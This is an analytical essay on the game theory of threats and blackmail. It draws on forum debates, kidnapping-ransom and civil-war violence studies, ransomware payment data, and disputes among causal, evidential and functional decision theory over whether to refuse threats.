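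The origin of a threatening disposition separates the clear cases, including the self-made sadist who was supposed to make the distinction collapse, but between them the difference is one of degree. A sharp line would have to specify how far a disposition must depend on its power to make people pay before it counts as strategic, and neither extreme works well. If any dependence is enough, hardly any human temper is natural, because anger must have frightened somebody into paying at some time. If only complete dependence counts, a Baron with a mild vengeful streak can practise until he is terrifying and still be classed as a natural threat, like a boulder.

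## Threats made to everyone

A threatener's decisions can depend on people's general habits, just as an inherited temper does, even if the threatener has no temper. The Baron, for example, would stop writing to countesses only if they all became known for refusing.

A forum exchange about extortion reached the same point. One participant held that the winning move is to ignore extortion, which makes it pointless, except against an extortionist who tries regardless of his chance of success. Another replied that extortionists should then try regardless, and that ransomware gangs probably do, since they can't tell in advance who will pay. The first answered that this works only where the chance of success is fairly high, and that among people who mostly refuse, an unconditional extortionist starts a war and loses. The second conceded this and added that the same is true of an unconditional refuser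 among unconditional extortionists.

### One in twenty-one

In another forum post, a mayor with many dark secrets live-streams a hypnosis session that leaves her unable to give in to blackmail, and would-be blackmailers give up. A later candidate plans to do the same. On election night the local crime boss sends a video of his own hypnosis, which will make him blackmail the new mayor even if she can't give in. In the post's payoffs, the blackmailer gains 20 and the target loses 10 if the target gives in. If the target refuses, the blackmailer loses 1 and the target loses 100. If the blackmailer makes no threat, both get zero.

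Suppose the boss can't tell who will pay, so he threatens everyone. If a share p of his targets pay, each threat earns him on average

20p − (1 − p) = 21p − 1,

which is positive as long as more than 1 target in 21 pays, or just under 5 per cent. The Baron needed to be 91 per cent sure of the Countess because exposing her would cost him 100. The boss loses only 1 when he does the harm, so he can afford to threaten strangers.

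The sender loses 21 each time a target switches from paying to refusing, but he writes to everyone whether all of them pay or only one in ten does. He cares whether people pay, but he changes his conduct only when he starts to lose money. Someone who watched him while the share of payers fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent would see no change and might wrongly conclude that he doesn't care.

### One target among mixed threateners

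A target usually doesn't know what kind of threatener she will meet. Let q be the chance that it is a targeted blackmailer, who predicts correctly with probability a whether she would pay. Otherwise she meets an indiscriminate threatener. With the payoffs above, she expects to lose

100(1 − qa) if she always refuses, and 10(1 − q + qa) if she always pays.

Refusing is therefore better only if

q > 90/(110a − 10).

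With perfect prediction, refusing is better than paying only if more than 90 per cent of threateners are targeted blackmailers. With 95 per cent accuracy, that share must exceed about 95 per cent. If accuracy is 10/11 or less, refusing is never better, even if every threatener is a targeted blackmailer. If half the threateners are targeted blackmailers, the other half threaten everyone, and accuracy is 95 per cent, a refuser expects to lose 52.5 and a payer 9.75.

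As before, the result depends very much on the price. If the blackmailer asked for 50, refusing would be better once perfect predictors made up more than half of all threateners. The calculation also assumes that the target meets one threatener, who always carries out a refused threat and always spares a payer, and that targeted blackmailers misjudge payers and refusers equally often. Most importantly, it assumes that the mixture of threateners is fixed. That is reasonable for a single target, whose choice hardly affects the mixture, but not for all the targets together.

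Suppose the crime boss can predict each person's response with 95 per cent accuracy, at no cost. In a town of 1,000 people where 600 would pay, he wrongly marks 30 payers as refusers, along with 380 real refusers. Threatening these 410 people brings in 600 from the 30 payers and costs him 380, so he threatens everyone regardless of his predictions. If only 300 people would pay, the group he marks as refusers contains 15 payers and 665 refusers. Threatening them would bring in 300 and cost 665, so he leaves them alone.

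| Share of the town that pays | Whom he threatens | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Everyone | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | Those he expects to pay | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.2% | No one | 0 | 0 |

He starts to choose his targets when the share of payers falls below about 49 per cent, and stops making threats when it falls below about 0.26 per cent. The same man with the same information is an indiscriminate threatener in the first town and a targeted blackmailer in the second. For him, the two names describe how he behaves in a given population, and he would switch from one to the other if people's habits changed. An agent who would go on threatening everyone at a loss is different from him, but nobody could tell them apart in the first town.

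### Refusing for other people's benefit

Each person does better by paying in the first town and by refusing in the second. The first town can become like the second only if people refuse while refusing still costs them 90 more than paying. If enough of them do, everyone gains, including those who paid throughout, so refusal is what economists call a public good. People tend to provide too little of a public good because they can benefit from it without contributing.

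If all 1,000 people pay the boss who can't predict anything, they lose 10,000 between them each time he writes. He starts to lose money once 953 of them refuse. If he learns that they will refuse only by threatening everyone and carrying out his threats, that round costs the town 95,770, and it takes until the tenth round for the town to be better off than if it had kept paying. If the 953 can convince him beforehand that they will refuse, their policy costs them nothing. In either case, the first person to refuse ends up 90 worse off and reduces the boss's income by about a thousandth.

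Stuart Armstrong discusses groups like this in *Blackmail, continued* (2014), and his readers suggested ways to organise refusal. One proposed that the refusers set up a common fund against blackmail and signal that they belong to it. Another pointed out that ten committed refusers among a thousand people who give in would still be vulnerable. A third thought the group should pay whoever would lose least by refusing, instead of relying on everyone to refuse, which would help if some people had little to lose from the harm. In the boss's town everyone has the same amount to lose, and compensating 953 refusers at 90 each would cost every inhabitant about 86.

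In the same discussion, a doctor in Finland said that patients' relatives often threaten complaints and bad press unless the doctor sends a fairly healthy grandfather straight to a nursing home, ahead of the queue. The doctor has never given in and has suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing. The doctor suggested that such threats often work in the United States because enough trials and press stories there have gone badly for doctors. If that is right, a Finnish doctor can refuse at little risk partly because trials and press stories have gone better for other doctors in Finland.

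### Making an example of the refuser

Armstrong describes American prosecutors as piling up charges so that a defendant facing an absurdly long sentence will plead guilty to something less. For this to work, they must occasionally try someone who rejects the offer and get the absurdly long sentence. A defendant who announces that he never bargains doesn't protect himself, because prosecutors can make him the example.

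An audience can also make a threat credible. The Baron gains nothing by exposing a Countess who has refused to pay, unless other people see it and become more likely to pay. With the payoffs used here, the blackmailer loses 1 by punishing a refuser and gains 20 from each extra payment, so he profits if punishment produces, on average, more than one extra payment for every twenty people punished. He then doesn't need hypnosis or a deposit to make him carry out the threat. A well-known refuser may even be the most useful person to punish, in which case her reputation, which would otherwise deter threats, makes her a more likely target.

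Armstrong considers a case in which everyone is perfectly rational and can read everyone else's mind. People who give in would know that the punished refusers were a different sort of person, so they would learn nothing from the punishments, and the prosecutor wouldn't bother threatening refusers. One of his readers added that refusers must show the blackmailer that they won't give in, and that the blackmailer must show everyone else that he can tell who would refuse. Otherwise, when he lets refusers off, the rest will think they can get off too. A refuser's safety therefore depends partly on what people who would have given in believe about her.

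Another reader thought that this assumed too clever a prosecutor, and bet that a typical one follows a short script: threaten many charges, seek a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and seek the harshest possible one if he doesn't. On this view, no signal from a defendant could affect the script. The reply was that prosecutors follow the script because it works, or because their superiors reward them for following it, which they do because it works. The justice system therefore does react, though slowly. Both views could be right, since the first is about a single defendant and the second is about all defendants together. Another reader, who had seen estimates that 90 per cent or more of cases end in plea bargains, argued that the courts couldn't cope if defendants stopped accepting them. This reader recalled an attempt to organise such a refusal in one district, but not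 how it had ended, and guessed that it had failed.

### Ransoms for hostages

Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers say their refusal protects their citizens. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether kidnappers respond to concessions. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, among them France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at certain dates. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in winning concessions increased later kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent for 2001–2013, depending on the group, and by 26 to 57 per cent for 1978–2013.

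These are large effects, though the groups are not as distinct as they sound. Eight of the ten paying countries also belong to the European group. In 2001–2013, kidnappers won concessions in 23.8 per cent of cases involving citizens of the ten, against 10.7 per cent for Americans, whose government officially makes none. (Families, employers and other governments sometimes do.)

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found little evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, along with 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving the French and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the firmest policies, therefore have the highest counts. New America's *To Pay Ransom or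 Not to Pay Ransom?* also found no clear link between ransom policy and the number of Western hostages taken since 2001. It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Raw counts can't show whether the policy deters kidnappers, because there may be more Americans in dangerous places, and even more Americans might have been taken hostage without it. But the counts are evidence against the idea that kidnappers carefully avoid people whose governments won't pay.

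Jenkins thinks that kidnappers mostly take whoever is available, and that criminal gangs in some countries sell their captives to terrorists. Nationality matters more after capture. In a West Point study he reviews, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages but 12 per cent of their other Western hostages. He attributes part of that gap to hatred of the United States. Even so, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from indiscriminate threateners, who would be as likely to capture a known refuser as anyone else but would treat her worse afterwards.

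The studies are easier to reconcile if paying and refusing affect everybody's risk. Suppose a French ransom persuades a gang to kidnap more foreigners, and the gang can't tell French travellers from American ones until it has caught them. The number of American hostages then rises along with the number of French ones, so comparing nationalities reveals no effect of ransom policy even if ransoms cause many kidnappings. The West Point study suggests that ransoms may lead groups to expand their operations generally. If risk is shared in this way, American and British refusals would also protect travellers of every nationality, whereas Brandt and colleagues credit them with protecting Americans and Britons. Jenkins notes that Brandt and colleagues assume kidnappers know whom they are taking, which is the assumption most in need of checking.

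Kidnappers can sometimes tell one category of target from another even if they can't judge individuals. When the Argentine government refused to make concessions in the 1970s, urban guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies sent their expatriates home, the kidnappers took local employees instead. In Brazil, where the government gave way, guerrillas obtained the release of 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. In both countries, guerrillas chose victims for whom someone would make concessions. The Argentine government's refusal protected its officials but shifted the kidnappings to companies.

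In Uruguay the government refused and the kidnappings continued. Many of them were for publicity and came with no demand. If the kidnapper gains 1 in publicity from a refusal instead of losing 1, his expected payoff, 20p + (1 − p), is positive even when nobody pays, so refusing will not make him stop. Jenkins also reports that terrorists may kill American hostages to put pressure on other nations whose citizens they hold, a much worse version of what Armstrong's prosecutor does. He concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs has reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions.

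### Shelling a village

Scholars of civil war draw a related distinction between selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, and indiscriminate violence, which falls on everyone in a place. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas gave the standard account in 2006. According to Cederman (2020), he explains selective violence by who controls the territory. In Kalyvas's account, armies resort to indiscriminate violence when they lack the information to identify insurgents.

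Indiscriminate threats are usually thought to backfire. If an army shells a village because some of its people help the rebels, a villager who has never helped them is no safer than one who has. By the payment rule, she has no reason to comply, and the rebels can at least offer her some protection. "Indiscriminate" here means that the harm does not depend on what the target does. The threatener may still consider who is likely to give in. An army might also stop shelling if the whole village turned against the rebels, in which case the harm depends on the village's conduct but not on any one villager's.

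Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, questioned the evidence for this view. Much of it comes from people who joined a rebellion after being attacked, and omits those who were frightened into staying at home, who may be the majority. He therefore studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Siroky and Dzutsati describe a Russian practice of firing barrages of varying length at random times, without any sign of enemy movement. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled, and compared the change in insurgent attacks in each pair over the same period. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling didn't provoke more attacks.

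Lyall offers two explanations. Shelling may cripple the rebels by driving away the people who feed, fund and hide them. Or villagers may blame the rebels for drawing fire, and respond by petitioning them to stop, changing sides or forming militias. Either could explain the 24 per cent fall, but only the second would show a group giving way to pressure that no member could escape alone. If the barrages were random, nothing a village did could have caused or prevented the next one. The study therefore provides evidence about how people respond to indiscriminate harm, but not about whether those inflicting the harm respond to what their victims do.

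### Ransomware when fewer victims pay

Ransomware comes closer to testing whether threateners respond to refusal, because more victims now seem to be refusing. According to figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. Yet the number of claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, when it should have fallen if attackers leave when fewer victims pay.

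Other sources give different payment rates. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortion, reported that 23 per cent of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, a record low at the time. Sophos (2026) found that 48 per cent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to its four-year average of about 50 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because Coveware also counts victims threatened only with the publication of stolen data, who pay less often. Refusal has clearly become common among those victims, but it is much less clear that victims who have lost access to their files refuse more often than they used to.

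The attackers' income has hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's totals as about $820 million for 2025 and $892 million for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it traces more payments, just as the 2024 total grew from a first count of $813 million. Attacks rose by 50 per cent and the payment rate fell by more than half, so there should have been about a third fewer payments, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to nearly $60,000.

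The crime boss's arithmetic may explain why attackers haven't left. The Record also reports that the average price of access to a victim's network, which gangs can buy from other hackers, fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If that were an attacker's only cost and every payer paid the 2025 median, he would need only one victim in 136 to pay in order to break even. Real attackers also have to pay for software, labour and money laundering, but even with costs twenty times as high, they would break even if about 15 per cent of victims paid. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show that they are indifferent to refusal, because the share of victims who pay may still be well above the level at which attackers would quit.

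They may instead become more selective, as the boss does in the second town. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) holds that ransomware gangs used to attack more or less at random, wherever they found a weakness, and that shrinking profits are now making some of them more selective. In one case a gang offered a BBC employee 15 per cent of the ransom for access through his work computer. But the selective gangs choose victims for their wealth, and a reputation for refusing to pay gives a firm little protection from gangs that consider only turnover. These wealthy victims pay less often than average, while Akira, which attacks as many organisations as it can and demands smaller ransoms, has a higher rate of payment.

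Differences between sectors also suggest that attackers don't choose victims by their willingness to pay. In Sophos's survey, 72 per cent of state and local government victims paid, compared with 32 per cent of retailers, so attackers who chose victims this way would have reason to concentrate on governments. But Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, describes attackers as "highly opportunistic" and says they don't consistently favour one sector at a given time of year. This is only weak evidence, since retailers may be easier to break into or may pay more when they do pay.

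Some evidence suggests that attackers respond to individual victims after the first attack. Experts who spoke to The Record said that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, because attackers now know they will pay. Poor security could also explain why the same organisations pay and suffer repeat attacks. If the experts are right, a gang that first attacks indiscriminately can later target the victims who paid, so refusing to pay may help to prevent a second attack even if it does nothing to prevent the first.

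Coveware makes the public-good argument openly, warning that even small "nuisance" payments keep the extortion economy going. It hopes that collective pressure will drive the payment rate to zero. Victims also have reasons of their own to refuse. Sophos found that 66 per cent of those with encrypted data recovered it from backups, 12 percentage points more than the year before, so they had less to lose by refusing. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), police who took down the LockBit gang in 2024 discovered that it had kept stolen data it had promised to delete. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients threatened solely with the publication of stolen data paid. A victim who doubts that payment will get the data deleted can refuse out of self-interest and still help others by making extortion a little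 less profitable.

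## Whether a target should refuse a threat because of how it arose

A company with good backups can refuse a ransomware gang because it would lose little by refusing. Refusal is harder to justify when the payment demanded is small, the harm would be ruinous and the threat has already arrived. Some decision theorists think a target should refuse even then, if the threatener would not have threatened a target known to refuse. Others think that once a threat has arrived, why it was made no longer matters.

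Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, examine a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information whose release would cost him and his target $1,000,000 each. He has written a program that, once started, sends the target a letter and publishes the information unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program himself once it is running. He predicts people perfectly, and he starts the program only if he predicts that the target will pay.

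### Three ways to decide

Carl follows causal decision theory, so he asks which of his possible acts would have the best effects. By the time he reads the letter, the program is running, and nothing he does can change that. Paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000, so he pays. He would have paid beforehand for a way to bind himself to refuse. But he didn't bind himself, and the blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so the blackmailer knows that it is safe to threaten him.

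Eve follows evidential decision theory, so she asks which act would be the best news, counting everything the act would be evidence for and not only what it would cause. She also pays the blackmailer. She and Carl disagree in another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, in which Eve has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so Eve pays. Carl refuses, because money doesn't remove termites. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, Eve's habit costs her $1,000 nine times in ten and never saves a house. (Yudkowsky and Soares call this blackmail too, but the sender threatens nothing, since he can neither cause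 the damage nor prevent it.)

Fiona follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both. She treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks what would happen if that output were different. This matters when someone else has worked out the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. It makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. The blackmailer's prediction is tied to Fiona's decision in the same way. If her procedure leads her to pay, he will have predicted that and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, he will have predicted that and left her alone. She therefore refuses, and would refuse even if she had already received the letter.

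Fiona doesn't treat every correlation this way. In an old problem about smoking, a lesion makes people enjoy cigarettes and also tends to give them cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Fiona smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what she decides. She sees a landslide in much the same way, but she thinks the actions of a predictor or a targeted blackmailer do depend on her decision.

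### If the threat would have come anyway

Fiona can also refuse a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose he wrongly takes 0.09 per cent of refusers for payers. If she is a refuser, she expects to lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. If she is a payer, she is certain to lose $1,000. She therefore refuses, even when she knows that she has received the letter only because he misjudged her. The two losses are equal at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since at the lower rate refusing would cost her only $110.)

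Fiona in effect uses the known-refuser test to decide what to do after the letter has come, rather than to classify the blackmailer. So her reason for refusing no longer applies if he would have threatened a known refuser too. The table shows the losses in the mechanical case for the three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Payer loses | Refuser loses | Fiona | Carl, once he has the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
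| Targeted blackmailer who predicts perfectly | $1,000 | $0 | Refuses | Pays |
| Indiscriminate threatener | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays | Pays |
| Unconditional harmer who asks for money | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

Fiona responds differently to the targeted blackmailer and the indiscriminate threatener, even though they send the same letter. Carl pays both. In a single encounter that nobody else will hear about, the distinction doesn't affect his decision. If he expected other blackmailers to hear that he had paid, he would count their future demands among the effects of paying, and would then want to know how they choose their victims.

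Even Fiona's choice depends on how common each kind of blackmailer is. Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the blackmailers she might meet threatens everyone, and the rest predict perfectly. Always refusing costs her $500 on average, less than paying would, so she refuses. But any letter she receives must come from an indiscriminate threatener, because the others would have left her alone. She therefore refuses a man who she can be certain would have threatened her anyway. Refusing ruins her in this case, but she does it because the same rule keeps the other 1,999 away. If indiscriminate threateners made up more than 1 in 1,000, she would pay whenever she received such a letter.

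### The one-dollar objection

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, calls such refusals insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a refuser could really face this choice, and that you are certain never to face a similar one again, so refusing won't deter anybody. He says that of course you should pay, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", even if the blackmailer would perhaps have left a different sort of person alone.

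The $1 demand makes the example vivid but also makes Fiona much less likely to refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Hardly any real blackmailer could judge people that well, so she and Carl would nearly always agree about real demands for $1. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer who does judge people that well, and then Fiona and Carl disagree as sharply as before.

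Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares think that results can settle the dispute, because people like Fiona end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received the letter, Carl loses $1 and Fiona loses everything. Over a lifetime, Fiona may do better because she gets fewer letters. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count lifetime results, as an engineer trying to build the most successful agent would, but which agent does best would still depend on the environment. For example, somebody might reward people for reasoning like Carl and punish them for reasoning like Fiona.

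Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair. They claim success only in problems where the outcome depends on what agents do, not on the theory behind it. Schwarz gives another example, in which nobody punishes anyone. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, while Carl, in the same position, has none and is happier.

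Schwarz also suggests that we could get refusals without a new decision theory by giving an agent like Carl a strong sense of pride. If the humiliation of giving in is worse for Carl than losing $999,000, he would rather lose $1,000,000 than pay $1,000, and a blackmailer who can see this will leave him alone. The vengeful baron changed himself in the same way, but he was the one making the threat. However, a proud Carl also refuses the indiscriminate threatener, and loses $1,000,000 where Fiona would have lost $1,000. To match her, he would have to feel humiliated only when giving in to people who had picked him out as someone likely to pay.

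### Coconuts and manuscripts

Fiona's defenders can reply to Schwarz that we should judge policies rather than single acts. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against a view of this kind, using two cases that he first published in the 1980s and returned to in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In the first, two people share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is much worse for him, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in, so threatening him can only get them both killed. Then the master has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, the master carries out his threat, and they both die.

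Parfit thinks that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer and irrational for him to keep the coconut. David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in one's interest to have. He at first accepted that the slave should let the bomb go off, but later said that nobody need stick to a disposition after learning that it has made his life worse. Parfit therefore changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the slave's life once and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. In this version the disposition has done the slave good overall, but it would be absurd for him to die for it minutes before being freed.

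In the second case, a robber says that he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless, so he will soon leave. In his insanity, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier said that these crazy acts were rational because they convinced the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched him take the drug and needed no more convincing. In that version, burning the manuscripts only does harm, though it still comes from a state that was well worth being in.

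Parfit's argument counts against inferring that refusing is rational from the fact that refusers do well. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that inference when they point out that Carl himself would pay to be bound to refuse. Shelly Kagan's objection to a similar argument of Gauthier's, which Parfit reports, also applies here. If Carl's theory is correct, Fiona's is false, and if Carl's is incorrect, the fact that it would lead him to choose hers is no evidence for hers.

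But Fiona's position isn't quite Gauthier's. She justifies an act by asking what would have happened if her procedure had given a different answer, not by the benefits that a disposition has brought her in the past. The robber who has seen the drug would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned, so she has no reason to burn them. She does have to keep the coconut if masters lapse rarely enough and slavery is bad enough. Here she and Parfit disagree, as she and Schwarz do about the dollar.

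The drug works even if the robber chose the house for its gold and never considered whether its owner gives in to threats. It would not have worked against a man who had come to kill the children whatever the owner did.

### Commitment or metaphysics

Another reply is that Carl and Fiona are answering different questions. Everybody agrees that a person who can bind herself to refuse, before anyone predicts her choice, should do so. Perhaps Fiona's theory is best understood as a theory of what to commit to, and Carl's as a theory of what to choose without a prior commitment. On this view, you can resolve today to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, and keep that resolution if a letter comes. Carl can accept that advice, since resolving today has good effects.

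This reply doesn't cover a target who had never thought about blackmail until she opened the letter, because nothing she resolves now can change a prediction the blackmailer has already made. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a forum essay, treats cases like hers, or that of an AI blackmailed as soon as it exists, as the only real point of dispute, and argues that refusing makes sense for her only if she accepts one of three claims about reality. The first is that there are other branches of reality in which her decision keeps her from being blackmailed. The second is that her decision can make it the case that she never received the letter. The third is that she is the abstract computation that determines what the blackmailer does, and not a woman reading a letter.

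The essay's author has some sympathy with these claims but expects most people to find them strange. He complains that Fiona's defenders rely on them without saying so. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory doesn't depend on any particular doctrine of free will or possible worlds. A defender could reject all three claims and insist that this is just how one ought to decide. She would then have a firm conviction but no neutral premise to support it, which is the position Schwarz said both sides were in.

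If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in detail, no unusual metaphysics is needed to justify refusing. A target can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her refusal causes him to leave the real woman alone. Even Carl would have a reason to refuse, provided he cared what happened to the original. The essay excludes such simulations because Fiona will also refuse some blackmailers whose predictions are crude, such as a man who guesses from a target's nervous manner without running a simulation she could mistake for herself. If such a blackmailer is right 60 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike, Fiona refuses when his price is more than two-thirds of the harm.

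### Who treats whose policy as fixed

Fiona does better than Carl because the blackmailer consults her policy before he acts. In mechanical blackmail, this is part of the set-up. In Armstrong's story, the Baron has the superior epistemic vantage because the Countess takes his tactic as settled. Armstrong notes that two players can't both have it over each other. The Countess's brother might have it over the Baron, and could then deter him by committing to shoot anyone who blackmails his sister. One reader asked what prevented the Countess from binding herself first, and the answer was that nothing did. The Baron can blackmail a Countess who takes his tactic as fixed, but nobody had shown that every Countess must take it as fixed.

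The mayor and the crime boss who both had themselves hypnotised are in the same dispute. The table uses their payoffs, with the boss's first. A "blind" boss commits to threatening the mayor without considering her policy. The last column describes a mayor who behaves as Fiona would if she knew which kind of boss she faced.

| | Mayor never pays | Mayor pays every committed threatener | Mayor pays only those who would threaten a refuser too |
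|---|---|---|---|
| Boss commits blindly | −1, −100 | 20, −10 | 20, −10 |
| Boss reads her policy and threatens only if she would pay | 0, 0 | 20, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the boss's choice is already fixed, the mayor can't do better than the policy in the last column. But that policy gives him a reason to become blind, since he gets 20 by committing blindly and nothing by reading. If she never pays, he has a reason to read, since committing blindly would cost him 1. So she should never pay if he will learn her policy before settling his own, and she should pay if he has already settled it. Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side gains by changing alone. In one the boss reads and the mayor never pays, and in the other he commits blindly and she gives in. (She could make a further exception for bosses who went blind in order to exploit her, but then she has to establish where each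 boss's blindness came from.)

Neither the mayor nor the boss can guarantee a win by making commitments about commitments. The mayor could commit to ignoring commitments to threaten, and the boss could commit to threatening people who ignore such commitments. The first reader of Armstrong's post imagined a Countess with commitments of this kind up to the highest level she could model. But each side can cover every level at once. The mayor can resolve to refuse, and the boss to threaten, regardless of what anyone else has resolved, and no higher-level commitment defeats that. If both do this, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1.

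Flexibility on both sides doesn't guarantee an answer either. One reader of the mayor's story wrote two small programs that each run the other to predict its choice before deciding, so they run forever without reaching a decision. The reader also argued that logic alone can't favour refusal, because swapping the labels in any proof that a target can always protect herself by committing would give a proof that a threatener can always succeed by committing. Each side does rank its own success first, the other's success second and a clash last. But the sizes of their losses may differ, and the reader's argument doesn't rule out a proof that uses those sizes.

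### Races to commit

If the advantage goes to whoever commits to a policy first, both sides have a reason to hurry, and writers on the forums call the result a commitment race. Someone who cares only about consequences will bully anyone he expects to give in, and will himself give in to anyone who has credibly bound himself. Who counts as first depends on how much each side knows about the other when deciding, rather than on the date. If the boss records his hypnosis on Monday and a mayor settles her policy on Tuesday without having heard of it, she is not giving way to it. Each side can therefore gain by deciding in ignorance of the other.

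People who decide in ignorance risk making bad decisions. Suppose two agents each resolve early on to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but their ideas of fairness differ slightly. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that it considers fair and the other considers unfair, so each is committed to punishing the other.

One answer is to commit to fair terms and reject unfair ones just often enough to make them unprofitable. This works well when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener badly. The Baron's threat is worth making only if he is about 91 per cent sure of payment, so the Countess can make it unprofitable by refusing at random one time in ten. If he threatens her anyway, he loses 1 on average and she loses 19, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. The policy works badly against the crime boss, who loses so little by punishing the mayor that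 she would have to refuse more than 20 times in 21.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that such a policy deters only someone who adjusts to it. He is writing about possible conflicts between advanced AI systems, but the argument applies to any two bargainers. The target doesn't adjust her policy to the threatener's, because that would let him exploit her. He has the same reason not to adjust his policy to hers, so she can't be sure that he does. He may make a large demand because he expects many people to comply if nothing they do can change it.

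Some defenders of refusal recommend being "updateless", which means following the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about the other side. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, because an agent can later work out what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But two updateless agents will each ignore the other's demands, which puts them back in a game of Chicken where both choose at the same time.

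The boss and the mayor can reach the worst outcome this way without either making a mistake. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she pays people who would threaten a refuser, and that otherwise she never pays. Committing to the threat without reading her policy then earns him 1.1 on average, while reading it first would earn him nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that he will learn her policy before settling his own, and that otherwise he has already committed blindly. Never paying then costs her 5 on average, while paying blind threateners would cost her 10. Given these beliefs, it makes sense for him to commit blindly and for her never to pay, and she then loses 100.

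They could avoid this if they reasoned similarly enough for each to treat the other's decision as tied to their own, like the two calculators. DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would be so similar. Two of them might accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Agents also won't necessarily all adopt the same way of bargaining, because the best way depends on whom they have to bargain with.

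### What might favour one side

DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. More kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so fair demands are safer, and evolution tends to favour a taste for fairness. A participant in the debate about commitment races added that a threatener has little to gain by bullying if he expects to meet many people whose moral rules or tempers stop them from giving in. He will waste his resources, and the others may unite against him. A refuser also needs only one general rule, which she can adopt before any particular threatener has heard of her.

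Other considerations favour the threatener. He chooses the moment, and can approach someone who has never thought about how she would respond to a threat. If carrying out the threat does her 100 times as much harm as it does him, she may not survive even one of the many clashes he could withstand.

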